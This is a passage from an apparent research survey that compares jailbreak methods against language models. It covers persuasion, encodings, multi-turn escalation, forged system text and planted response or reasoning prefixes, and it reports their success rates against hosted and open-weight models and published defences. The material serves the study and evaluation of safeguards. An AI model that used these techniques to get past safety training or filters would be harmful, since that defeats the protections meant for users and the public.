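The next month, *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) got around the filter by starting from fluent text. Its search begins with a handwritten role-play prompt and has a language model produce variants of it. It then keeps and recombines the variants that make an affirmative opening most likely, which is also GCG's objective. On Llama-2-7B's chat model, AutoDAN's prompts had an average perplexity of 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of AdvBench requests and GCG on 45.4%. With a perplexity filter, GCG's success rate fell to zero and AutoDAN's stayed at 60.8%.

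Liu and colleagues calculated those rates by searching responses for refusal phrases, though a second check by a GPT model gave AutoDAN a slightly higher score. They also removed Llama-2's system text for these tests, and they acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when that text is strong. Prompts found on Vicuna worked on Llama-2 only about 6% of the time, so readable text didn't make transfer easy. Still, Jain and colleagues had tested their filter against a modified version of an existing attack, and the filter failed against a different one.

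### Plausible contexts

AutoDAN started from a much older kind of prompt, in which people write a story or a role that makes a harmful answer seem appropriate. These prompts target refusal training by exploiting the model's willingness to play along. Wei and colleagues tested a popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website, and it succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and the training went far enough that Claude refused even a harmless request presented in the same way. However, at least one other attack succeeded on Claude for each of the 32 requests, so the training gave little protection against other kinds of attack.

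Ordinary persuasion can also jailbreak a model, without a fictional setting. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as citing evidence or appealing to emotion, and trained GPT-3.5 to rephrase harmful requests with them. Within ten trials per request, they obtained harmful answers more than 92% of the time from Llama-2-7B's chat model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like Qi and colleagues, they counted an answer only if GPT-4 gave it the top score for harmfulness. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that persuasion still got past the safeguards of several models, and that the models differed in which principles of persuasion worked on them. Training against the arguments that work on one model may therefore do little to protect another.

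*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which automates this trial and error. One language model writes a prompt, the target responds and a judge scores the response. The attacking model then uses the response and score to write a new prompt. PAIR needs no access to the target's parameters. With at most 90 queries for each of 100 requests, it succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama-2 and never on Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, a tiny fraction of the number GCG needs on an open-weight model.

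Claude 2 did much worse against ReNeLLM, the method introduced in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023). ReNeLLM rewrites a request without changing its meaning, then places it in a routine task, such as completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text. On all 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, a single prompt succeeded 69.6% of the time on Claude 2 and 58.9% on GPT-4. With six candidate prompts per request, the rates rose to 97.9% and 96.0%. Ding and colleagues developed the prompts against Claude 2 and reused them on the other models.

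In the same test, PAIR had a 5.8% success rate on Claude 2, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain the difference. PAIR's instructions steer the attacking model towards logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play, and Anthropic had probably trained against at least role-play. ReNeLLM's tasks look like everyday work, and each contains a gap for the model to fill. As in a prefix attack, the model has to continue a document that has already been started. ReNeLLM is still a prompt attack because the document is in the user's message.

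### Encodings and ciphers

Unlike rewriting, which keeps a request readable, encoding hides it from any filter that can't decode it. Encoding may also put the request in a form that refusal training didn't cover. For this mismatched generalisation to work, the model must still understand the encoding. Ding and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues found that ciphers absent from a model's general training data don't work. Wei and colleagues saw the same limit with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of ROT13 requests and unclear answers to 62%. Unclear answers are often a sign that a model hasn't understood the request.

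The Base64 attack worked best when both the request and the response were encoded. Encoding only the request produced harmful answers 9% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. Encoding only the response produced them 6% and 3% of the time, and encoding both produced them 34% and 38% of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that the words a model has already written help determine whether it refuses, and that encoding the response reduces their influence. If so, the attack works partly through the response's early tokens, as a prefix attack does, as well as by disguising the request.

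"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" advises developers to aim for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as capable as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64 will miss both harmful requests and harmful answers written in it.

Results on current models depend heavily on what counts as success. The translations that Nguyen and colleagues tested exploit a similar gap in training coverage, and their measured success rate fell from nearly total to nearly zero when the judge changed. Combinations of disguises may matter more than single ones. The strongest attack in Wei and colleagues' experiment combined Base64 with a requested opening, a ban on refusal wording and several formatting demands. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise combines techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that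 refusal training did not prepare it for the mixture.

### Repetition, long conversations and forged text

Some attacks rely more on chance than on disguising the request. Hughes and colleagues introduced one called Best-of-N in 2024. It makes small random changes to a request, for example to its spelling and capitalisation, and keeps sending new versions until one gets a harmful answer. It targets refusal training that rarely fails. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. Struppek and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1 that plain repetition can also achieve a lot, so only the success beyond what repetition achieves can be attributed to the changes.

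Crescendo, a 2024 attack by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, spreads the request over a conversation. It opens with a harmless question on the topic, and each later message builds on the model's previous reply and asks for slightly more. A filter that checks messages one at a time may flag none of them. Zou and colleagues found a smaller version of this in 2023. Their suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2, but the researchers sometimes succeeded by first playing a simple word game with the model that replaced key terms in the request with substitutes.

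Crescendo, like the prefix attack, relies on compliant text that is already in the context when the model writes its next words. In Crescendo, the model, not the attacker, writes this text over several turns, so each piece has to get past refusal training and any output filter. The attacker needs only a chat window, so a provider can't prevent the attack by switching off prefill.

Attackers can also forge such text inside the user's message, as earlier dialogue, reasoning or instructions from the operator. This exploits how the model identifies who wrote what, which Ye and colleagues found to depend partly on style. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness unintentionally in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against defences for prompt injection, and in most of its attempts it ended up imitating system messages. Against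 StruQ, a defence that trains a model on examples of injected instructions, this approach succeeded in every case they tried.

If the software converts typed text that looks like an assistant header into the real special tokens, an attacker can end their own message and write the start of the reply. The model then receives the same input as in a prefix attack, even though the attacker only had access to the user message.

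### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers reported impressive results for most of the defences they proposed after 2023. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, argue that many of these results reflect weak testing. Researchers often tested a defence against a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts, or against a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

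*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) had already fitted its attacks to the target model, and one of those on Claude 2.0 combined a prompt with prefill. Nasr and colleagues applied this approach on a larger scale to 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or human testers. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the best prompts to make the next batch. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

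Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The first, RPO, adds optimised text to the prompt to block harmful behaviour. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. One successful prompt presented the request as background for a spy thriller, much like the role-play prompts of 2023. The second, Circuit Breakers, trains a model so that internal states leading towards harmful text produce nonsense instead. Reinforcement learning defeated it 100% of the time. These results seem conclusive for both defences, especially as Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the judge hadn't wrongly counted failed attacks as successes.

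The other results mostly concern prompt injection, but they show the same pattern. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search 96%. The search also beat three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. It had access to each filter's confidence score, which a hosted service doesn't have to reveal to its customers, so the filter results probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could do.

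In a contest with more than 500 participants, at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario on a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A provider with millions of users is in a similar position, because a single successful prompt can spread quickly.

Researchers disagree about how much computing power a test should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no real limit, on the grounds that a defence which falls to a day of work on ordinary hardware isn't secure. Jain and colleagues had argued for a fixed budget, because attacks on language models take so much computation that a defence which greatly increases the amount needed is useful. Both positions are reasonable, because whether a defence can be broken is a separate question from how much computation it takes to break it. The 98% attack success rate against RPO shows that the defence can fail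 on nearly any request, but not how many attackers would bother or whether RPO increased the computation they needed.

An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but not that it is secure against every attack. Jain and colleagues tested their perplexity filter adaptively in 2023, and it passed because the simulated attacker still used GCG.

### Why scores from different papers disagree

Many papers have tested attacks on Llama-2-7B's chat model, so it offers a rough check on how reproducible these results are. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Coalson and Hong ran several of the older attacks on it with the same 200 requests. Ding and colleagues had done something similar in 2023.

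| Attack on Llama-2-7B chat | Paper that introduced it | Ding and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 40.6% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 60.8% | 14.8% | 3% |
| PAIR | 4% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Persuasion | over 92% (ten trials) | not tested | 2.2% |

Even the ranking of the attacks changes between papers. AutoDAN beats GCG in the paper that introduced AutoDAN but scores far below it in the other two. GCG's score looks stable across these three papers, but Chao and colleagues measured it at 2% on the same model.

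The number of search steps can't explain the 2% figure, since Chao and colleagues used 500 steps, as Zou and colleagues had. The judge explains some of it. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 responses. They chose Llama Guard because it rarely counted a failed attack as a jailbreak, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That error rate would lower a score of 56% to roughly 30%, not 2%. Chao and colleagues also used different requests and kept the models' default system text, which may account for much of the rest. Nobody can tell how much from the published scores, because several things changed at once.

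Hosted models add another difficulty because a name like GPT-4 covers several versions. GCG suffixes from Vicuna and a related model succeeded 46.9% of the time on the version that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023. Chao and colleagues had a 4% success rate with suffixes from Vicuna on a version from January 2024. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites a third study, by Niloy and colleagues, that reports a 65.1% success rate.

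A success rate on a hosted model also doesn't show why an attack worked. Wei and colleagues designed their attacks around competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and the attacks succeeded, but they couldn't inspect GPT-4 or Claude and describe their evidence for the two explanations as indirect. Like the divergence analysis, a success rate doesn't show whether a model missed the harm in a request or recognised it and complied anyway.

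## Experiments with prefix attacks

Shallow alignment makes a model's refusals depend on how its response begins, and prefix attacks exploit this weakness. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that some models of that year, including Llama-3.1, could refuse every GCG and PAIR prompt and still be extremely vulnerable when the attacker wrote the start of the response.

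Researchers have since adapted prefix attacks to stronger defences by changing the length and position of the inserted text. They use longer prefixes against models trained to stop after beginning a harmful answer, because a model that stops after a few harmful words may not stop after several paragraphs. They insert prefixes into the reasoning of models that check a request before answering it.

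### The first attacks, 2023 and 2024

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that suffix searches such as GCG are unnecessary on open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model locally can write the affirmative opening that those searches try to make likely.

Vega and colleagues tried two kinds of opening for a model's response on 485 AdvBench requests. One agreed to help and restated the request. The other also began the answer itself and broke off mid-sentence after a few words. They expected a model to have difficulty switching to a refusal partway through a sentence that had already begun to comply. A base version of Llama-2 wrote these longer openings in about a second each, whereas a suffix search can take one or two hours per request.

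The extra words made a large difference on Llama-2-7B's chat model. One author scored the responses by hand and found that 0.4% were harmful for plain requests, 35.3% after the simple agreement, and 90.9% after the unfinished sentence. This scoring counted a response as harmful even if the model backtracked at the end, and some of the answers were vague or possibly wrong. On Vicuna, which had little safety training, both openings succeeded about 85% of the time according to the classifier Llama Guard. For Llama-2's responses after the unfinished sentence, the classifier's figure was only 66.2%, compared with 90.9% by hand. Vega and colleagues thought the classifier relied too much on phrases like "I'm sorry" and missed the harmful text around them.

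In 2024, Jiang and colleagues extended the attack to eight models, four of them hosted, using all 520 AdvBench requests. They compared a fixed opening ("Sure, here is"), one that restated the request, and openings that an uncensored model wrote for each request. They used a newer version of Llama Guard to classify the responses.

| Model | Plain request | Fixed opening | Restated request | Written by another model |
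|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 83.8% | 53.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 24.2% | 11.0% | 48.1% |

Restating the request worked better than the fixed opening on average, but only because of the results on Claude 2.1. It worked much worse than the fixed opening on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama-2 and Claude 3 Opus. Openings written by another model worked best on average, but Jiang and colleagues generated five of them per request, which may have given that version more chances to succeed.

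Anthropic's API at the time let callers write the start of Claude's reply, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used this in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They combined a prewritten opening with an elaborate prompt, allowed up to 100 tries, and reported 100% success on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested the opening without the elaborate prompt on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

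| Model | Opening alone, one try | Opening alone, ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 30% | 68% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 66% |

If every request had the same 36% chance of succeeding on each try, almost 99% of them would succeed at least once in ten tries. Only 66% did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some requests must have had a much lower chance of succeeding than others.

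The choice of judge affects the measured success rate here too. For Claude 3 Haiku, the success rate within ten tries was 32% when judged by matching refusal phrases and 98% when judged by GPT-4. Phrase matching usually overstates success, but it may have understated it here because a response can contain both a refusal phrase and harmful text.

### A test on 50 open-weight models

The early experiments covered few models and few kinds of opening. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, on 50 open-weight models from six developers, using the 179 requests in ClearHarm. They designed none of the strategies for a particular model.

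Of the two judge models that had to agree on a success, one rated how much the response would help someone cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as harmful. The other gave a yes-or-no verdict. Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if both judged the response to request $r$ harmful with variant $v$ of strategy $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, there are two success rates:

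$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v).$$

The best-strategy rate measures the success of an attacker who already knows which strategy works best on a model and tries its five variants, while the any-strategy rate assumes the attacker tries all 115 prefixes. For the baseline without a prefix, Struppek and colleagues split the 115 responses to each plain request into 23 groups of five and compared the most successful group with the best strategy.

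| Model | No prefix, best group of 5 | Prefix, best strategy | No prefix, 115 tries | Prefix, all 115 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
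| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

The number of tries is equal, so repetition can't explain the gap between the columns. Sending Kimi-K2-Thinking the plain request 115 times succeeded for 8.9% of the requests, while 115 planted openings succeeded for all of them. For DeepSeek-R1, the five-try columns are more informative because repetition alone succeeded for most requests within 115 tries. Results on the 313 StrongREJECT requests were similar, with any-strategy success rates between 79.6% and 96.5% on these six models.

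Of the 50 models, 13 are base models, which have no refusal training to defeat. Most of these 13 answered the large majority of the requests at least once without a prefix. The six models in the table are better evidence about current refusal training than the full set.

The requests in ClearHarm are mostly for general information. Struppek and colleagues didn't test requests that need specialised technical work or check whether the harmful answers were correct. They expect most of the answers to be correct, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

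### What the opening says and how long it is

With five tries allowed per request, a generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six models. An agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The most successful strategy, text that imitated a system instruction, reached 73.7%. Invented academic citations and openings that announced a set of instructions each reached about 67%.

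A model can still refuse or continue with something harmless after a planted "Sure", as Zhu and colleagues saw with generic openings on Llama-3. The choice of opening changes $h$ in the toy calculation.

Strategies that scrambled the text, for example by reversing words or splitting them with punctuation, were among the weakest. Scrambling can help hide a request in a prompt attack, but a prefix attack doesn't require hiding anything from the model. Claiming an innocent purpose for the information also worked poorly.

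The ranking of strategies varied by model. Switching to another language worked well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking but not in general. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best single strategy had a success rate of 32.4%, while trying every strategy raised it to 75.4%, so different strategies must have worked on different requests. A developer who tests only one strategy could easily conclude that such a model is safe.

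The effect of length is harder to establish, because a longer opening usually also contains more of the answer. Jiang and colleagues planted the first zero to nine tokens of a harmful response and found that the probability of the response rose with each addition. Part of that rise is probably automatic, since the model no longer has to produce the planted tokens. In Vega and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2, the large gain came from a few words that also began the requested content. Struppek and colleagues leave a systematic study of length to future work.

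There are examples of attacks with much longer prefixes, but little systematic measurement. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) planted 100 to 200 tokens of generic or placeholder harmful text in the replies of a Claude model that the paper describes as deeply aligned. The model then wrote harmful responses, some more than 4,000 tokens long. The planted text was easy to construct and didn't need to contain real information. A model can therefore recover from a short harmful opening but fail to recover from a longer one, though the examples don't show how often this happens.

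### Larger models were no safer

In 2023, larger models seemed to resist prefix attacks better. When Vega and colleagues started the model's response with an unfinished opening, the attack succeeded 66.2% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 51.1% on Llama-2-13B, as classified by Llama Guard. Struppek and colleagues found no such pattern across the newer model families they tested.

The main evidence that larger models are no more resistant to prefix attacks is the any-strategy rate, which is a poor test because it is close to 100% for most models and leaves little room for size to make a difference. The best-strategy rate is more sensitive, and it also shows no general benefit from size. In the Llama 3 family, it was 87.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 91.1% for a model with 405 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, then returned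 to 81.6% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the largest was the most vulnerable.

Larger Llama models refused plain requests more reliably. Over 115 tries with no prefix, the 1-billion-parameter model complied with 83.7% of the StrongREJECT requests and the 405-billion-parameter model with 29.1%. With all the available prefixes, the rates were 93.0% and 90.7%. An evaluation based on plain requests would have shown a large improvement with model size, but that improvement almost disappeared under a prefix attack.

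### Prefixes in the reasoning

For reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mostly placed the prefix at the start of the reasoning. Where the model allowed it, they also tried leaving the reasoning empty and placing the prefix in the answer. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next largely continued to reason despite the attempt to close their reasoning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b complied with only 25.1% of requests when the prefix was in its reasoning, even with all 115 openings tried. It usually continued the prefix for a few words, wrote that its policy disallowed the request and then refused. When the reasoning was empty and the prefix was in the answer, the rate was 100%.

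Leaving the reasoning empty made gpt-oss-120b easier to attack even without a planted opening. Over 115 tries at each plain request, the attack success rate was 0.6% with normal reasoning and 29.6% with none. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on the check it writes in its reasoning, and an attacker who can delete that check doesn't need a prompt that gets past it.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It complied with 83.2% of plain requests over 115 tries when it reasoned normally, but only 14.0% when Struppek and colleagues skipped the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 65.9% to 8.9%. The most likely explanation is that these models write harmful material while reasoning about a request and the judges counted it, so skipping the reasoning removed that material.

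Prefixes worked on these models in both the reasoning and the answer. The best strategy on DeepSeek-R1 did better in the reasoning (96.1%) than in the answer (66.5%), while on Qwen3-14B it did better in the answer (89.4% against 55.3%). A developer would therefore have to test both positions.

Skipping the reasoning also makes the model less capable, which is a drawback for the attacker. gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With empty reasoning and a planted opening, almost every strategy reduced its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. A drop like this could matter a great deal for a request that needs several steps of technical work, though it matters little when the request needs only recalled facts.

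Struppek and colleagues then wrote prefixes for particular models. For gpt-oss, their prefix imitated the short safety check that the model normally writes, but approved the request. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests, about as often as the best strategy with empty reasoning, and reduced the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. The harmful responses averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies.

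A similar imitation raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. Ending the reasoning immediately after the planted text raised it to 83.8%. Much of the model's apparent resistance was therefore to openings that didn't sound like its own reasoning. The researchers did little tuning of these prefixes, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

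### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

When prefixes placed in the reasoning succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its answer. Struppek and colleagues count such a response as a successful attack. They instruct one of their judges to treat any response containing useful harmful information as a violation, even if warnings or refusals come before or after it.

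This is the right choice for open-weight models because the person running the model can read everything it writes, even if it ends with a refusal. Struppek and colleagues also inspected successful attacks by hand and found that the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code, rather than loosely written as reasoning sometimes is.

Counting harmful reasoning as a successful attack even when the model refuses in its answer would be wrong for a hosted service that never shows the reasoning to the user, because the attacker receives only the refusal. It would also hide from developers that the model recovered, though too late to keep harmful content out of its reasoning. A table with separate columns for harmful reasoning and harmful answers would address both problems, but the published success rates don't separate the two.

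The judges disagreed about Qwen3-Next Thinking to a surprising degree.

| Judge | Best strategy | All 115 openings |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 87.7% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 97.2% | 100% |
| Both on the same response | 32.4% | 75.4% |

According to each judge alone, at least one opening worked on nearly every request. Both judges counted the same response as a success much less often. In one published example, the model gave detailed harmful information in its reasoning and then refused. The first judge scored this as strong assistance and the second marked it harmless. Since both had to agree, the response didn't count, despite the rule about later refusals.

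One example can't show how often this happened. But it means the 75.4% figure, which makes Qwen3-Next Thinking look like the most resistant of the six models, could reflect how the judges treated mixed responses as much as the model's own safeguards. The model was nearly as vulnerable as the rest when scored by either judge alone.

### Planted reasoning with and without an opening

Struppek and colleagues usually let the model continue reasoning from the planted words. Brůna and colleagues instead planted a finished piece of reasoning to test whether it could jailbreak a model by itself. They used three kinds of opening (none, a fixed agreement to help, or one that restated the request), each with and without planted reasoning. They sent 100 AdvBench requests under each of the six conditions to three hosted models released between October 2025 and April 2026, for a total of 1,800 cases.

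An uncensored model wrote a harmful plan for each request, and the researchers added a closing sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further. DeepSeek's API has an editable reasoning field, so they put the plan there. For Gemini and Claude, they put it at the start of the answer, between markers that made it look like reasoning.

| Planted text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
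|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Opening that restates the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning and fixed opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and restated request | 97% | 76% | 0% |

The reasoning had no effect by itself, but on DeepSeek V4 Flash it raised the success rate of the fixed opening by 46 percentage points and that of the opening that restated the request by 20. Each rate is based on about 100 responses, so the difference between 97% and 99% on Gemini is not meaningful, but the effect of adding reasoning on DeepSeek is far too large to be chance.

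The toy calculation describes this pattern well. Planting an opening sets $a$ to 1, so the resulting success rate estimates $h$. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, adding the planted reasoning before the fixed opening raised $h$ from 0.19 to 0.65. With the planted reasoning but no planted opening, the product of $a$ and $h$ stayed at zero, which suggests that $a$ barely moved. A full plan for complying apparently changed the first words of the answer very little, though it strongly affected what came after them.

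Brůna and colleagues attribute the result to where the planted text stops. The reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so many next tokens are plausible, including those the model learned to use in refusal training. The fixed opening stops mid-sentence, just before the content it introduces, where a refusal would be an awkward continuation. Vega and colleagues broke off their openings mid-sentence in 2023 for the same reason.

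The results on Gemini give this explanation some support. In those tests, both the fake reasoning and the fixed opening were in the answer, so position can't explain why the fake reasoning failed and the fixed opening succeeded. The difference must come from the text itself, plausibly from the way it ends.

Brůna and colleagues didn't measure the next-token probabilities at the point where the planted text stopped. The reasoning they planted always ended with a complete sentence, while the openings always stopped mid-sentence. Only the openings included a statement to the user agreeing to help. A direct test would plant reasoning that stops mid-sentence and an opening that ends with a complete sentence, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

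The finding also applies only to reasoning that the attacker has finished. Struppek and colleagues had high success rates with prefixes in the reasoning alone, partly because they let the model continue the reasoning and counted the harmful text it wrote there. When the reasoning was already complete, the model's next words were part of its answer, so it could refuse immediately. One example that Struppek and colleagues give of a prefix made for Qwen3-Next Thinking closes the reasoning and then begins the answer, which is the combination that worked for Brůna and colleagues.

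Reasoning may also help a model return to refusal after it starts to comply. When the attacker left its reasoning alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted the openings better than Gemini did. After the fixed opening, 22% of its responses began to comply and then broke off, and these don't count as successes in the table. Brůna and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea, but the support is weak because the two models differ in their training and in much else, and Gemini's optional safety filters were off by default.

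The study has other limits. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and a target, and the hand check covered only one condition on that model. Each request got one try per condition, so the rates aren't comparable with Struppek and colleagues' 115-try figures, and a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest evidence that a developer can make a model resist short prefixes. In 2024, a planted opening alone succeeded on Claude 3 Haiku 64% of the time in one try. The requests and judges weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 64% to 1%. Anthropic now says it evaluates new models for susceptibility to prefill. Brůna and colleagues suggest that Claude's growing ability to notice planted text may help, although Wang and colleagues found that noticing it was only weakly related to departing from it.

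With planted reasoning and the fixed opening, 8% of Haiku 4.5's responses gave some harmful content before breaking off. The planted openings were short, and the planted reasoning contained a plan for answering instead of a partly written answer. The 100 to 200 tokens of harmful text in *Any-Depth Alignment* pose a different problem, and Brůna and colleagues didn't test Haiku 4.5 on anything similar.

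## Both attacks tried on the same models

Most experiments with prefix attacks compare them with the plain request. Researchers have to run prefix attacks and prompt jailbreaks on the same models with the same requests to learn which kind is stronger and whether both defeat the same defences. Few have done this, and usually one kind of attack had an advantage.

### Six hosted models

In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison. They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to six hosted models that supported prefill, the newest from February 2025. Their two prompt attacks were PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request, and ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a routine task such as completing code.

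They also tried two prefix attacks. One planted the same short affirmative opening every time. The other, the optimised prefix, works much like PAIR except that the attacking model $A$ writes the start of the response. After each failure it produces a new opening,

$$p_{i+1} = A(q, p_i, r_i),$$

from the request $q$, the last opening $p_i$ and the target's last response $r_i$. The loop stops when a judge model rates a response harmful or the attack reaches a set number of rounds. The table gives attack success rates according to a judge model.

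| Model | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Fixed prefix | Optimised prefix | ReNeLLM + fixed | ReNeLLM + optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8% | 81.5% | 57.1% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.2% | 76.4% | 48.7% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 39.0% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3% | 37.7% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
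| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.9% | 63.7% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 74.4% | 85.8% |

The optimised prefix beat both prompt attacks on the first four models. ReNeLLM did better on the two Claude models, and succeeded about five times as often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues also scored responses by matching phrases, which ranked the four separate attacks in the same order on each of the first four models.

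The fairest comparison is between PAIR and the optimised prefix. Both use an attacking model that learns from the target's responses, and both steer it towards logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. The main difference is that PAIR puts the attacking model's text in the prompt, while the optimised prefix puts it at the start of the response. The optimised prefix had more than double PAIR's success rate on DeepSeek V3 and nearly double on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little more than half on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing ReNeLLM with the fixed prefix is much less fair, because only ReNeLLM adapts its text to each request.

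Even the fairer comparison has gaps. The paper doesn't give the maximum number of rounds or name the judge, so PAIR and the optimised prefix may have had different numbers of tries. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests by giving the plain request as many tries as the prefix attack. PAIR and ReNeLLM dated from 2023, so developers had had more than a year to train against them, while the optimised prefix was new. The comparison didn't include any of the stronger adaptive prompt attacks that Nasr and colleagues later used.

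### Obstacles in a row

Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's responses to the optimised prefix often broke off after a few words, and guessed that a separate filter was stopping them when it detected harmful content. Such a filter could explain the reversal on Claude, since a prefix attack sends the request undisguised and tends to get a plain answer. ReNeLLM disguises the request, and the code or table it asks for may also make the answer harder to recognise.

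The guess is plausible but far from established. Anthropic may instead have trained Claude to end its own reply after a few words when it met a planted opening. An output filter would also have had to miss most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the combined attack, which the judge rated harmful 85.8% of the time. The later version of the paper, *Prefill-level Jailbreak*, tested defences, and *Sockpuppetting* cites it as evidence that conventional filters offer limited protection against prefix attacks.

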